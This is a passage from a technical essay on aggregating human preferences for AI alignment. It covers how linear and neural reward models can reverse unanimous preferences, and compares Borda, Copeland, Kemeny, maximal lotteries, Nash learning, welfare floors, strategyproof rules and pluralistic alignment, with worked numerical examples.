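*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this failure affects a wide class of training methods. Each time an annotator prefers a to b, the method adds ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) to the total loss, where r is the reward and ℓ is never negative. The theorem covers every ℓ that takes a value below ℓ(0) and is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing. Examples are the logistic loss behind the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential loss and the hinge loss. For any such ℓ, there are answers and annotators for which the linear reward that minimizes the total loss reverses a unanimous preference.

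The assumptions about annotators favor the method. Each annotator ranks all the answers without ties or mistakes, according to a linear reward over the same features as the model's, and the loss counts every pair. Missing data and noisy labels therefore can't explain the failure. Limits on what the model can express can't explain it either, since the developer could respect every unanimous preference by copying any one annotator.

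The proof begins with three answers that two groups rank in opposite orders, then adds a near-copy of each. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that one near-copy is enough, so the table uses the original three answers and one near-copy. Two thirds of the annotators give detail a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 2. The other third give detail a weight of −1 and clarity a weight of 0.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Score for the two thirds | Score for the one third | Fitted score |
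|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C2 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C2 to C, the larger group because it is clearer and the smaller group because it is less detailed. The two groups disagree about every other pair. Weights of about 0.33 for detail and 0.21 for clarity minimize the logistic loss, but they rank C2 below C.

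The five disputed pairs largely determine these weights because the answers in each pair have far more different features than C2 and C do. Reversing C2 and C adds only 0.0006 to the loss compared with scoring them equally. If each answer's score could be set independently, the same comparisons would put C2 1.14 points above C.

(Ge and colleagues' own version has six answers, and a footnote gives the larger group equal weights on the two features. Those weights would reverse the group's preference between C and its copy. A heavier second weight gives the ranking the proof needs, so the theorem stands.)

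The fitted reward also goes against the majority. Two thirds of the annotators share the complete ranking A, B, C2, C, and a linear reward could reproduce it. The fitted reward therefore violates a condition that Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking the model can express, the rule returns that ranking.

A gap of 0.001 will hardly change the trained policy's output. Even with β = 10, training makes C2 only about 1% less likely relative to C. But responses with similar features can differ in important ways. If C2 differs from C by a "not" in a sentence about a drug dose, the two may be close together in feature space, yet readers would still need the model to rank them correctly.

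### Does a more flexible reward help?

Developers often train the features along with the weights, and Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case. The obvious hope is that a more flexible reward would avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that two kinds of flexibility are not enough:

- Polynomials of any fixed degree can still reverse a unanimous preference.
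- So can neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, for some finite limit on the size of their parameters.

Two features and three annotators are enough in both cases, and two of the annotators can have identical preferences.

For polynomials, the proof starts from the scores that would be best if each answer could be scored independently. It places the answers so that the function −x − y produces exactly those scores, and uses enough answers that no other polynomial of the chosen degree does. It then adds a near-copy of an answer, with slightly more of both features, x and y. Everyone prefers the copy, but the function gives it a lower score.

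The construction uses more answers when the reward is more flexible. It uses 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. For networks, it uses 27 at width 2 and about 1.5 million at width 100. These numbers come from one method of proof, so smaller examples may exist. The result also depends on fixing the model's flexibility before choosing the answers. If a developer fixes the answers first, a sufficiently flexible model can score each one separately, and Borda's guarantee holds again for those answers. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but they have not proved it.

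They also argue that unanimity matters most when the "voters" are principles instead of people. Hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree, but some developers base comparisons on a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one answer can easily be better on all three. A violation then means that the reward model gives a higher score to an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful, which can't be defended as a compromise between the principles.

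### Changing the data

Developers can also change which comparisons they train on. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those between answers outside the training data, under three main conditions. At least two annotators must weigh the features differently, the differences between compared answers must point in all directions equally often, and those differences must all have the same length. The result holds for the logistic loss and many others.

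With such balanced data, and weights of a given size, an annotator's loss depends only on the angle between the reward's weights and the annotator's own. If a reward reversed a unanimous preference, the developer could turn its weights towards the direction everyone prefers. This would reduce the angle to every annotator's weights and lower every annotator's loss, so the original reward can't have been the best fit.

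The developer can easily make the differences equal in length by rescaling each one before computing the loss. In the four-answer example, this alone puts C2 back above C. But rescaling doesn't guarantee in general that a unanimous preference survives, because the directions may still be unbalanced. Balancing the directions without equalising the lengths isn't enough either, and Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample in which the lengths vary only slightly.

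Covering all directions is much harder, because language models commonly use thousands of features and a developer may have to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a developer would need. Their theorem is a good reason to look for gaps in the data, but it does not yet give developers a procedure to follow.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with balanced data, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits them with a reweighting that enforces both this condition and respect for unanimous preferences. They also doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable here. If two groups have opposing views, the condition makes the reward jump from one view to the other as support passes 50%, whereas a developer may prefer a gradual change.

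### Adding unanimity as a constraint

Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting rule. They first tried training on majority labels, which achieves pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. No rule based only on which option the majority prefers in each pair can guarantee unanimity for linear rewards.

Their proof uses nine answers described by four features. Eight of the answers score 1 or −1 on a single feature and 0 on the rest, while the ninth scores 1/5 on all four. Majorities prefer the ninth answer to each of the others, but no linear reward can put it first. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the weights. This is always less than the largest weight (ignoring signs), which is the reward of one of the other eight answers. The rule must therefore rank another answer above the ninth. Whichever answer that is, Ge and colleagues can construct five annotators who produce the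 same majorities and all prefer the ninth answer to it.

The repair, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works as follows:

1. Find every pair on which all annotators agree, and allow only weights that rank those pairs correctly.
2. Give each answer its Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins.
3. Put first the answer with the highest Copeland score that any allowed weights can rank first.
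4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue to the end.

Allowed weights always exist, because each annotator's own weights qualify. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if most annotators do, and the leading answer stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking.

In the four-answer example, the rule returns A, B, C2, C, which is the larger group's ranking. This corrects the order of C2 and C, but the smaller group now has no influence on the other five pairs. Under the usual loss, the scores of A and B at least depended on the smaller group's size.

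The rule can also produce the same ranking for two separate groups but a different one when the developer pools them. Ge and colleagues give an example with groups of five and three people, in which the rule ranks a above b for each group but b above a for the combined population. They found a similar problem with Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees least often with annotators' pairwise preferences. When limited to linear rewards, Kemeny's rule handles merged groups consistently but can violate unanimity. Adding unanimity as a constraint prevents this, but the rule then no longer handles merged groups consistently.

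The practical drawbacks are probably larger. The rule requires the majority preference on every pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, so 1,000 answers to one prompt would involve 499,500 pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from samples, but one careless label is enough to remove a constraint. The rule also determines only the order of the answers, while the policy's training depends on how far apart their scores are. Its guarantee covers only the answers that annotators compared, and a reward model mostly scores new ones. Ge and colleagues say that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

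A developer could keep the ordinary loss and add only the unanimity constraint. In the four-answer example, the lowest-loss weights that don't score C above C2 would score the two equally, so the developer would also have to decide how far above C to score C2.

### Does a richer representation make things worse?

If two answers have identical features, the reward model must score them equally, so even a unanimous preference between them becomes a tie. Richer features would separate them, but according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff*, they can also expose Condorcet cycles, which no single score can reproduce.

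The paper starts from the excess loss, which is how much worse a reward predicts people's choices than someone who knew the exact vote share on every pair. It proves that this loss is the sum of two parts:

- Embedding loss comes from answers that the features fail to distinguish.
- Agreement cost measures how badly the scores fit the vote shares that remain visible through the features.

In the paper's example, two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. The answers have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give answers 1 and 3 the same score. A model that uses both features can give all three answers different scores, but no scores can match all three majority preferences, because those preferences form a cycle.

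With one feature, answers 1 and 3 together win half their comparisons with answer 2, so the best reward scores all the answers equally. The excess loss is 0.057 for each pair of different answers, and all of it is embedding loss. With both features, the best reward still scores all the answers equally and the excess loss is the same, but all of it is now agreement cost. Adding the second feature makes the cycle visible without making the predictions worse.

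More generally, a score function that can use extra features can also ignore them, so adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss. The paper's experiments used synthetic preferences and real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the number of features grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, as predicted, but their total was often lowest at an intermediate number. The best possible rewards can't produce that last result, so it probably reflects imperfect fitting.

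Richer features help preserve a unanimous preference as long as the reward can use them freely. Once each answer can have its own score, the Borda argument applies even if other answers form a cycle. In the four-answer example, the features already distinguish every answer, so the embedding loss is zero and the linear formula causes the reversal of C2 and C. The agreement cost combines this reversal with the real disagreement about the other pairs, so a developer who looks only at the total loss won't notice it.

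### How to test for the failure

An auditor needs pairs of answers where people agree on which is better, and a few labels per pair are weak evidence of that. If five out of five annotators choose the same answer, the share of the population who disagree could still be as high as 45% (at the 95% confidence level). With 60 out of 60, the limit is about 5%. It may be easier to follow Hollender and Kraiczy and use principles as the voters, with a person or another model judging each pair on each principle. Auditors could also make their own pairs by taking a good answer and introducing an error that nobody would want, such as a wrong date. The two answers in each pair would then be close in wording, and the theorem suggests that close pairs are most at risk.

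The auditor scores both answers with the reward model and counts how often the worse one scores higher. Such reversals can have several causes, including too little training, so the auditor next checks whether shared parameters are responsible. For a few prompts, the auditor could collect judgements on all 45 pairs among ten answers, train the reward model on them, and also fit a separate score to each answer, with no shared parameters. If the separate scores rank a unanimous pair correctly and the reward model still reverses it after thorough training, the likely cause is the restriction that shared parameters place on the reward.

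If the reward is linear in the features, another check is to see which kinds of difference dominate the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest doing this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Unanimous pairs that differ in a direction the comparisons rarely cover deserve extra tests.

Such tests are needed even when a model is highly accurate on ordinary comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes an experiment by Hornischer and Terzopoulou, who trained neural networks to imitate standard voting rules. The networks predicted the winners accurately but often violated the conditions that define those rules, especially on unfamiliar kinds of profile. Training on examples chosen to illustrate a condition did not reliably help. Penalising violations in the loss worked better, though it could produce a rule unlike any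 of the standard ones. According to the survey, certifying that a learned rule meets such conditions beyond the cases tested is an open problem, so an audit can find violations but can't yet rule them out.

None of these works reports how often a large trained reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues prove that it can happen, as do Hollender and Kraiczy. The experiments on representation used small text encoders and measured losses, not reversals. This evidence doesn't yet show whether the failure is common in deployed models.

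## Choosing a different rule for combining preferences

A more flexible reward model would follow the Borda count more closely. But the Borda count can fail to pick an answer that most people rank first, and adding a paraphrase of one answer can change which answer wins. Developers who object to this need a different rule, and each of the main alternatives has drawbacks of its own.

### Maximal lotteries

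When majority preferences form a cycle, a rule that picks a single winner must go against at least one majority. A maximal lottery instead picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

The definition uses a game in which two players each name an answer, and the player with the less popular answer pays the other the majority's margin. If 55% of annotators prefer the first player's answer and 45% the second's, the first player receives 10. Let M(y, z) be the payment to a player who names y when the opponent names z (negative if the player has to pay). A lottery p is maximal if, for every answer z,

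Σ p(y) · M(y, z) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all answers y. An opponent then can't expect to profit, whichever answer they name. At least one such lottery always exists.

In the 30/45/25 population, answer 1 beats answer 2 by 10 points, answer 2 beats answer 3 by 50, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 40. In a cycle of three answers, the lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so answers 1, 2 and 3 get 50%, 40% and 10%. The table shows how much each answer contributes to the lottery's expected margin.

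| Opponent names | From answer 1 (50%) | From answer 2 (40%) | From answer 3 (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer 1 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| answer 2 | +5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| answer 3 | −20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |

Answer 1 gets half the probability although it has the lowest Borda score. It is the only answer that beats answer 2, and it does so narrowly, so the lottery must give it a high probability to prevent an opponent from gaining an advantage by always naming answer 2.

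If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. So if users split into two firm camps of 55% and 45%, the larger camp gets its answer every time. The randomness deals with cycles and does not give minorities a proportional share.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues turned this game into a training method, Nash learning from human feedback. The developer first fits a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle, which a single score per answer cannot. The developer then looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

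maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. For a single prompt, the exact solution is the maximal lottery. Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice the model plays against itself. In one version, the developer samples several answers, rewards each according to how often people prefer it to the others, and repeats. As in RLHF, a penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point.

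Nash learning handles many near-copies well. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred A to B, and adding B2, a paraphrase of B, made B the Borda winner. Under Nash learning, A keeps all the probability because it beats both B and B2 by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never matter to a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, but B2 is worded slightly better, so 50.1% prefer B2 to A and most prefer B2 to B. Adding B2 then moves all the probability from A to B2, although hardly anyone ranks the two wordings differently against A.

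*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends the method partly because of a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, only maximal lotteries satisfy versions of unanimity and independence while treating everyone equally. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because the collective comparison of lotteries need not be transitive. The independence condition is weaker than it sounds. It requires only that opinions about answer 3 not affect the comparison of two lotteries over answers 1 and 2. Removing answer 3 would still raise the probability of answer 1 from 50% to 100%.

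The paper tests Nash learning against RLHF by asking a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, for its favourite colour. For each population, a program drew 2,048 comparisons from invented people with fixed rankings. One copy of the model then learned from a reward model and another by self-play. Where the table lists an answer without shares, the copy gave that answer almost every time.

| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
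|---|---|---|
| 2 people: red, blue; 3 people: blue, red | blue | blue |
| 2 people: red, green, blue; 3 people: blue, red, green | red | blue |
| one person each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | green | about a third each |

Adding green as an option changed RLHF's choice from blue to red, although nobody's preference between those two colours had changed. When the preferences formed a cycle, the three colours had almost equal Borda scores, so RLHF's choice among them was arbitrary.

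The results match the theory, but the setting was small enough to solve by hand. The self-play method also had an advantage because it looked up the exact vote shares in the data, while RLHF had to learn a reward model. With real answers, Nash learning must estimate preferences for pairs that nobody has compared.

### How much average welfare a rule can lose

Majority margins don't measure how strongly people hold their preferences, so a maximal lottery can miss the answer with the highest average utility. A rule's distortion measures how large this loss can be. It is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best policy's average utility to that of the policy the rule chooses. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half the best possible average utility.

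Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The number η measures how consistently users choose the answer with higher utility. At η = 5, they choose it 99.3% of the time when the two utilities differ by 1, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

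They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This bound is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.53 at η = 5 and about η/2 for larger values. Nash learning achieves it exactly. The Borda count's distortion is at least about η when η is large, and Gölz and colleagues showed only that it grows no faster than η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) improved this upper limit to twice the formula above for voters who rank all the answers. The same limit holds for Copeland's rule.

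An example at η = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. One user in ten values answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other users value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.044. Answer a has an average utility of 0.100, and each of the others has 0.040. Yet every pairwise vote is a tie, because a's few supporters choose it 99.3% of the time and the other users choose against it 55.5% of the time, so the data can't identify a as the best answer. If there are many answers, any rule will usually choose one whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower than a's.

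The proof for Nash learning is short. As the difference in utility grows from 0, the chance of choosing the better answer rises most steeply at the start, at a rate of η/4. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises by s = σ(η) − 1/2. It follows that, for every user,

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · u(x) − s · u(y).

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the best average utility. Averaging the inequality over users and answers therefore gives

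0 ≤ (η/4) · W(Nash) − s · W(best),

where W is average utility. The ratio W(best)/W(Nash) is then at most η/(4s), which equals the lower bound.

RLHF can do much worse when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. In an example where η is again 5, 97.5% of users value answer c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while the remaining 2.5% value only b, at 1. Answer b wins 3.1% of its comparisons with c, and a wins 3.0%. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the reward model will score b above a. This ranking does no harm if the policy can move to c. But if the starting model almost never produces c, training mostly shifts probability from a to b, and average utility ends up near 0.025 instead of 0.195. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with η, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same.

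Their construction requires the compared answers to be very unlike the ones the starting model gives. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by drawing comparisons from the model they are about to train, although the paper leaves open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers match the model's own.

The bounds also rest on the strong assumptions that there is unlimited data for a single prompt and that η is the same for everyone. If users make several comparisons each, the lower bound applies only to rules that rarely choose an answer that loses to all the others. The worst cases are extreme too. In the example of unavoidable loss, nine in ten users get almost nothing from any answer, which is unlikely to be true of people who keep using an assistant.

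### Groups that do badly under the best average

A method can do well on average and still leave some groups worse off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and trained several methods. For each group, they then divided the welfare of the best single lottery for that group by the welfare the group received. The groups overlapped. One included everyone, and others were defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise.

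For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning but only 1.12 when every coffee was equally likely. Nash learning raised welfare for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups brought the ratio down to 1.08.

In a second study, a language model played people of various ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Nash learning had a ratio of 1.36, better than the 1.74 from choosing each answer equally often. Two of the six answers were wrong, so choosing equally was a poor policy for nearly everyone.

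### Max-min training

If everyone must get the same policy, a developer can use max-min training to prioritize the worst-off group. The developer estimates a reward for each group, then trains the policy to make the lowest group average as high as possible. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF.

The result of max-min training depends on how well off each group is to begin with. In the college example, 80% of users gain 1 point if the assistant leaves out a grant for poorer students, and 20% gain 8 points if it mentions the grant. Suppose both groups get 0 from the answer they like less. Under max-min training, the assistant mentions the grant only one time in nine, because that gives both groups the same average, 8/9 of a point. But if the poorer students start 8 points lower, they are never better off than the others, and the assistant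 should always mention the grant.

People's comparisons are the same in both cases because they reveal only differences between answers. The developer has to decide what counts as an equal starting point, and that decision can determine the policy.

Halpern and colleagues add that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which of two answers a more egalitarian rule should rank higher, because a tied vote may result from either indifference or strong disagreement.

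### Setting a floor under everyone's welfare

A less extreme approach is to maximise average welfare subject to a limit on how badly anyone does. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, turn this into a standard optimisation problem. They assume that each question has two possible answers, and that a person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Let α be the difference in features between the two answers to a question, and let q be the probability that the model gives the first. The model's impact is the average of α · (q − 1/2) over the questions users ask.

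The impact, a list of numbers, is enough to work out anyone's welfare, because each person's gain over a coin toss is a weighted sum of its entries, with weights specific to that person. The possible impacts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Finding the best policy under a welfare floor is therefore a linear programming problem, for which fast methods exist.

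Suppose a model must choose between a frank and a gentle answer to half the questions, and between a detailed and a short answer to the other half. Nine of its ten users gain 1 point from a frank answer, while the tenth loses 4. All ten gain 1 point from a detailed answer, so the model should always choose it over the short one.

| Aim | Share of frank answers | Welfare of each of the nine | Welfare of the tenth | Average |
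|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest average | 100% | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| highest average with nobody below 0 | 62.5% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.281 |
| max-min | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

The floor of 0 has the same effect as counting the tenth user 2.25 times, the weight at which the gains and losses from frankness balance. Max-min is the special case in which the floor is the highest level everyone can reach. A developer can also set floors for groups by using each group's average preferences.

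Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and answers from language models. They fitted each person's weights and calculated what each policy would give them. For the language model answers, some of the 2,387 annotators did worse than under a coin toss, both when the policy maximised average welfare and when it followed RLHF. A floor on each person's welfare removed these losses, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose floors constrained the policy.

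People mostly wanted the same things to different degrees on kidneys and food, but they often wanted opposite things on trolley problems and language model answers. A floor is most likely to matter when people want opposite things.

The method requires an estimate of each person's preferences and a fixed list of features that captures what they care about. Using it also requires a reason to protect each person who falls below the floor. If the tenth user's only loss is distaste at what strangers read, the floor makes everyone else worse off to satisfy a nosy preference.

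### Loss functions that imitate other voting rules

Developers who want to keep a reward model can instead change its loss function. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two replacements for the logistic loss. Let Δ be the winning answer's score minus the losing answer's score in one comparison.

The Soft Kemeny loss for each vote is σ(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. When τ is small, the loss is near 0 if the winner scores higher and near 1 if it scores lower, regardless of the size of the gap. The total therefore approximates the number of votes that the scores contradict, which is what Kemeny's rule minimises. In the 30/45/25 population, the rule returns the ranking 2, 3, 1, which contradicts 110 of the 300 votes and overrules only the narrowest majority.

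The Soft Copeland loss is

−tanh(b · (σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2) · Δ².

The first part is an S-shaped curve that steepens as b grows, and the second is a small penalty on large gaps. Averaged over annotators, the first part is the majority's margin on the pair multiplied by an S-shaped function of the gap in scores. If the curve is steep and the penalty small, minimising the total again means contradicting as few votes as possible, which is Kemeny's rule. It is therefore doubtful that this loss is a version of Copeland's rule, as An and colleagues present it. In the 30/45/25 population, Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, while this loss would rank the answers 2, 3, 1. Training on majority labels with the ordinary loss is a more reliable way to get Copeland's rule.

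In tests with five to nine invented alternatives, each with its own score, Soft Kemeny came much closer to Kemeny's ranking than the logistic loss did. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority. That result doesn't distinguish Copeland's rule from Kemeny's, because both choose the alternative that beats all the others when there is one.

Both losses would probably be harder to use on a full-sized model. The logistic loss has its largest gradient on pairs the model gets badly wrong. Under Soft Kemeny, the gradient shrinks as the error grows, so training could leave a large mistake in place.

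### When people answer strategically

The methods above all assume that annotators answer honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is hard to guarantee. Suppose a rule picks a single winner, at least three answers can win, and people may hold any ranking. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule must always choose the same person's favourite.

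A rule that chooses at random can still reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the 30/45/25 population, suppose some of the people who rank the answers 1, 2, 3, amounting to 2% of all annotators, falsely claim to prefer 2 to 1. Answer 1's lead over answer 2 falls from 10 points to 6, and the maximal lottery's probabilities for answers 1, 2 and 3 change from 50%, 40% and 10% to about 52%, 42% and 6%. Answer 1 is now more likely to be chosen even though it lost votes, so the people who lied get their favourite more often and their least favourite less often.

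Under a welfare floor, users can gain by exaggerating their losses. With a floor of 0, if the tenth user claims to lose 8 from frankness when the true loss is 4, the share of frank answers falls from 62.5% to 56%, and the user's true welfare rises from 0 to 0.125.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that annotators can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises a cautious estimate of total welfare. Under the second method, one annotator can ruin the policy for everybody by claiming to care greatly about a feature that nobody cares about.

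They also prove that, with k annotators and no further assumptions, any method that never rewards annotators for lying can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof treats the method as a voting rule. A voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed annotator, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed answers, both of which may be nearly worthless.

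Under **random dictatorship**, the developer draws an annotator at random and gives that person's favourite answer. In the 30/45/25 population, the three answers are chosen with probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%. Annotators gain nothing by lying, because a report matters only when its author is drawn. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* points out that a model trained only to predict text already works a little like this, since it reproduces what people wrote and gives more weight to those who wrote more.

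Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can at least approximately reproduce the average effect of random dictatorship. Ordinary RLHF can also come close, but only if the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model assigns them. Training the model harder to get high reward scores removes the protection against people lying about their preferences.

Random dictatorship can reduce welfare. Alipour and Goyal prove that its distortion grows with the number of answers. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the same answer out of 1,000 and gets nothing from the rest. Because the preference is so slight, people's first choices are almost random, and a random annotator picks the good answer only about one time in 1,000. The Borda count would find it by pooling many comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured only a limited loss of welfare in their four sets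 of real choices, where no small group cared overwhelmingly about something that most people mildly opposed.

**Voting by issue.** Another option is to settle each two-answer question separately, for example by majority vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying about their preferences if each person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare from each question. A vote on one question then affects nothing else, and exaggerating has no effect because a vote records only which side a person supports.

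These rules are called unanimous only in a weak sense: if everyone has identical preferences, the rule follows them. Such a rule can still choose a model that everyone likes less than another. Suppose three annotators consider three kinds of request. Each annotator wants the model to refuse a different kind, gaining 3 if it refuses and losing 3 if it helps. On the other two kinds, each gains 1 if the model helps and loses 1 if it refuses. A two-to-one majority favours helping with each kind, but a model that helps with everything gives each annotator −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, while one that refuses everything gives each 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Random dictatorship is also worse for everyone than refusing everything, with an expected welfare of −1/3 for each annotator.

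Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). The developer estimates each annotator's feature weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. If three annotators give frankness weights of −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2. If the last annotator instead claims a weight of 300, the median is still 2, but the average jumps from 1.3 to 100.

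The method limits what anyone can gain by lying, and the limit shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs. It assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is questionable for language, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. Under this assumption, the best policy depends only on the sign of the median, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

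Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the policy approaches the best average welfare with enough annotators and data, but this can't hold for every population. If 90% of people give frankness a weight of 1 and 10% give it −12, the median weight is positive but the average is negative. Ignoring constants, their bound is useful only if the number of comparisons per annotator exceeds the number of features times the square of the number of annotators. With 100 annotators and 10 features, each annotator would have to make more than 100,000 comparisons.

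Strategic answers are probably a bigger risk when a developer learns from public feedback, which organised groups can flood, than when it hires annotators who have little stake in the result. A developer that hires annotators can reasonably give more weight to the other columns in the table below. The table assumes that each rule can treat every answer separately, without the shared parameters that can make a reward model reverse a unanimous preference.

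| Rule | Respects unanimity | Effect of near-copies | Chooses a majority's favourite | Average welfare in the worst case | Resists lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard RLHF) | yes | can change the winner | not always | loses a factor of about η, more with a penalty for moving from the starting model | no |
| Copeland (majority labels) | yes | can change the winner in a cycle | yes | loses a factor of about η | no |
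| Kemeny | yes | can change the winner in a cycle | yes | unclear | no |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | yes | none for exact copies, but near-copies can matter in close votes | yes | loses a factor of about η/2, the best possible | no |
| Max-min or welfare floors | yes | none if utilities are known | not always | falls as the floor rises | no |
| Random dictatorship | between single answers, but not between whole models | other answers keep their shares if people choose without error | only in proportion to its support | loss grows with the number of answers | yes |
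| Majority vote on each issue | on each question, but not between whole models | does not arise with two fixed answers | yes, on each question | no guarantee if a minority cares much more | yes, if welfare adds up across questions |

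## Building models that differ by user or group

The Borda count, maximal lotteries and welfare floors all produce one policy that everybody shares. If a disagreement affects only the person who reads the answer, the developer doesn't have to resolve it, because the model can answer each user differently. Tone, length and many other everyday preferences can be handled this way, but more decisions remain collective than the idea of a personal model suggests.

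### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to reflect several legitimate viewpoints instead of one averaged preference. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
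- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a chosen viewpoint, such as a school of philosophy or a set of values.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

Each form still requires someone to make a decision for everybody, as the 30/45/25 population shows.

| Form | What the model does | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | shows answers 1, 2 and 3 together | which answers are reasonable |
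| Steerable | gives the answer that fits the chosen viewpoint | which viewpoints to offer |
| Distributional | gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25% | whose opinions to match |

To find the reasonable answers, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their responses and perhaps setting a minimum level of support. All three answers qualify with a minimum of 20%, but raising it to 28% excludes answer 3, even though 70% of annotators prefer it to answer 1. A very low minimum, however, can make a fringe view look as well supported as the others.

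For steerable models, Sorensen and colleagues would rule out some viewpoints, such as hateful ones, and they warn that broad labels encourage stereotypes. For distributional models, they ask whose opinions a general chatbot should match, and point out that such a model would express a harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

Matching a population is also a poor way to serve individuals. A model that matches the 30/45/25 population without considering who is asking gives users their favourite answer 35.5% of the time (0.30² + 0.45² + 0.25²), whereas always giving answer 2 would satisfy 45% of them. Distributional pluralism makes more sense for simulating a survey or keeping a story generator varied. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) argues more generally that accurate predictions about individuals don't show that a system represents a population,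 or vice versa.

### A hidden variable for each user

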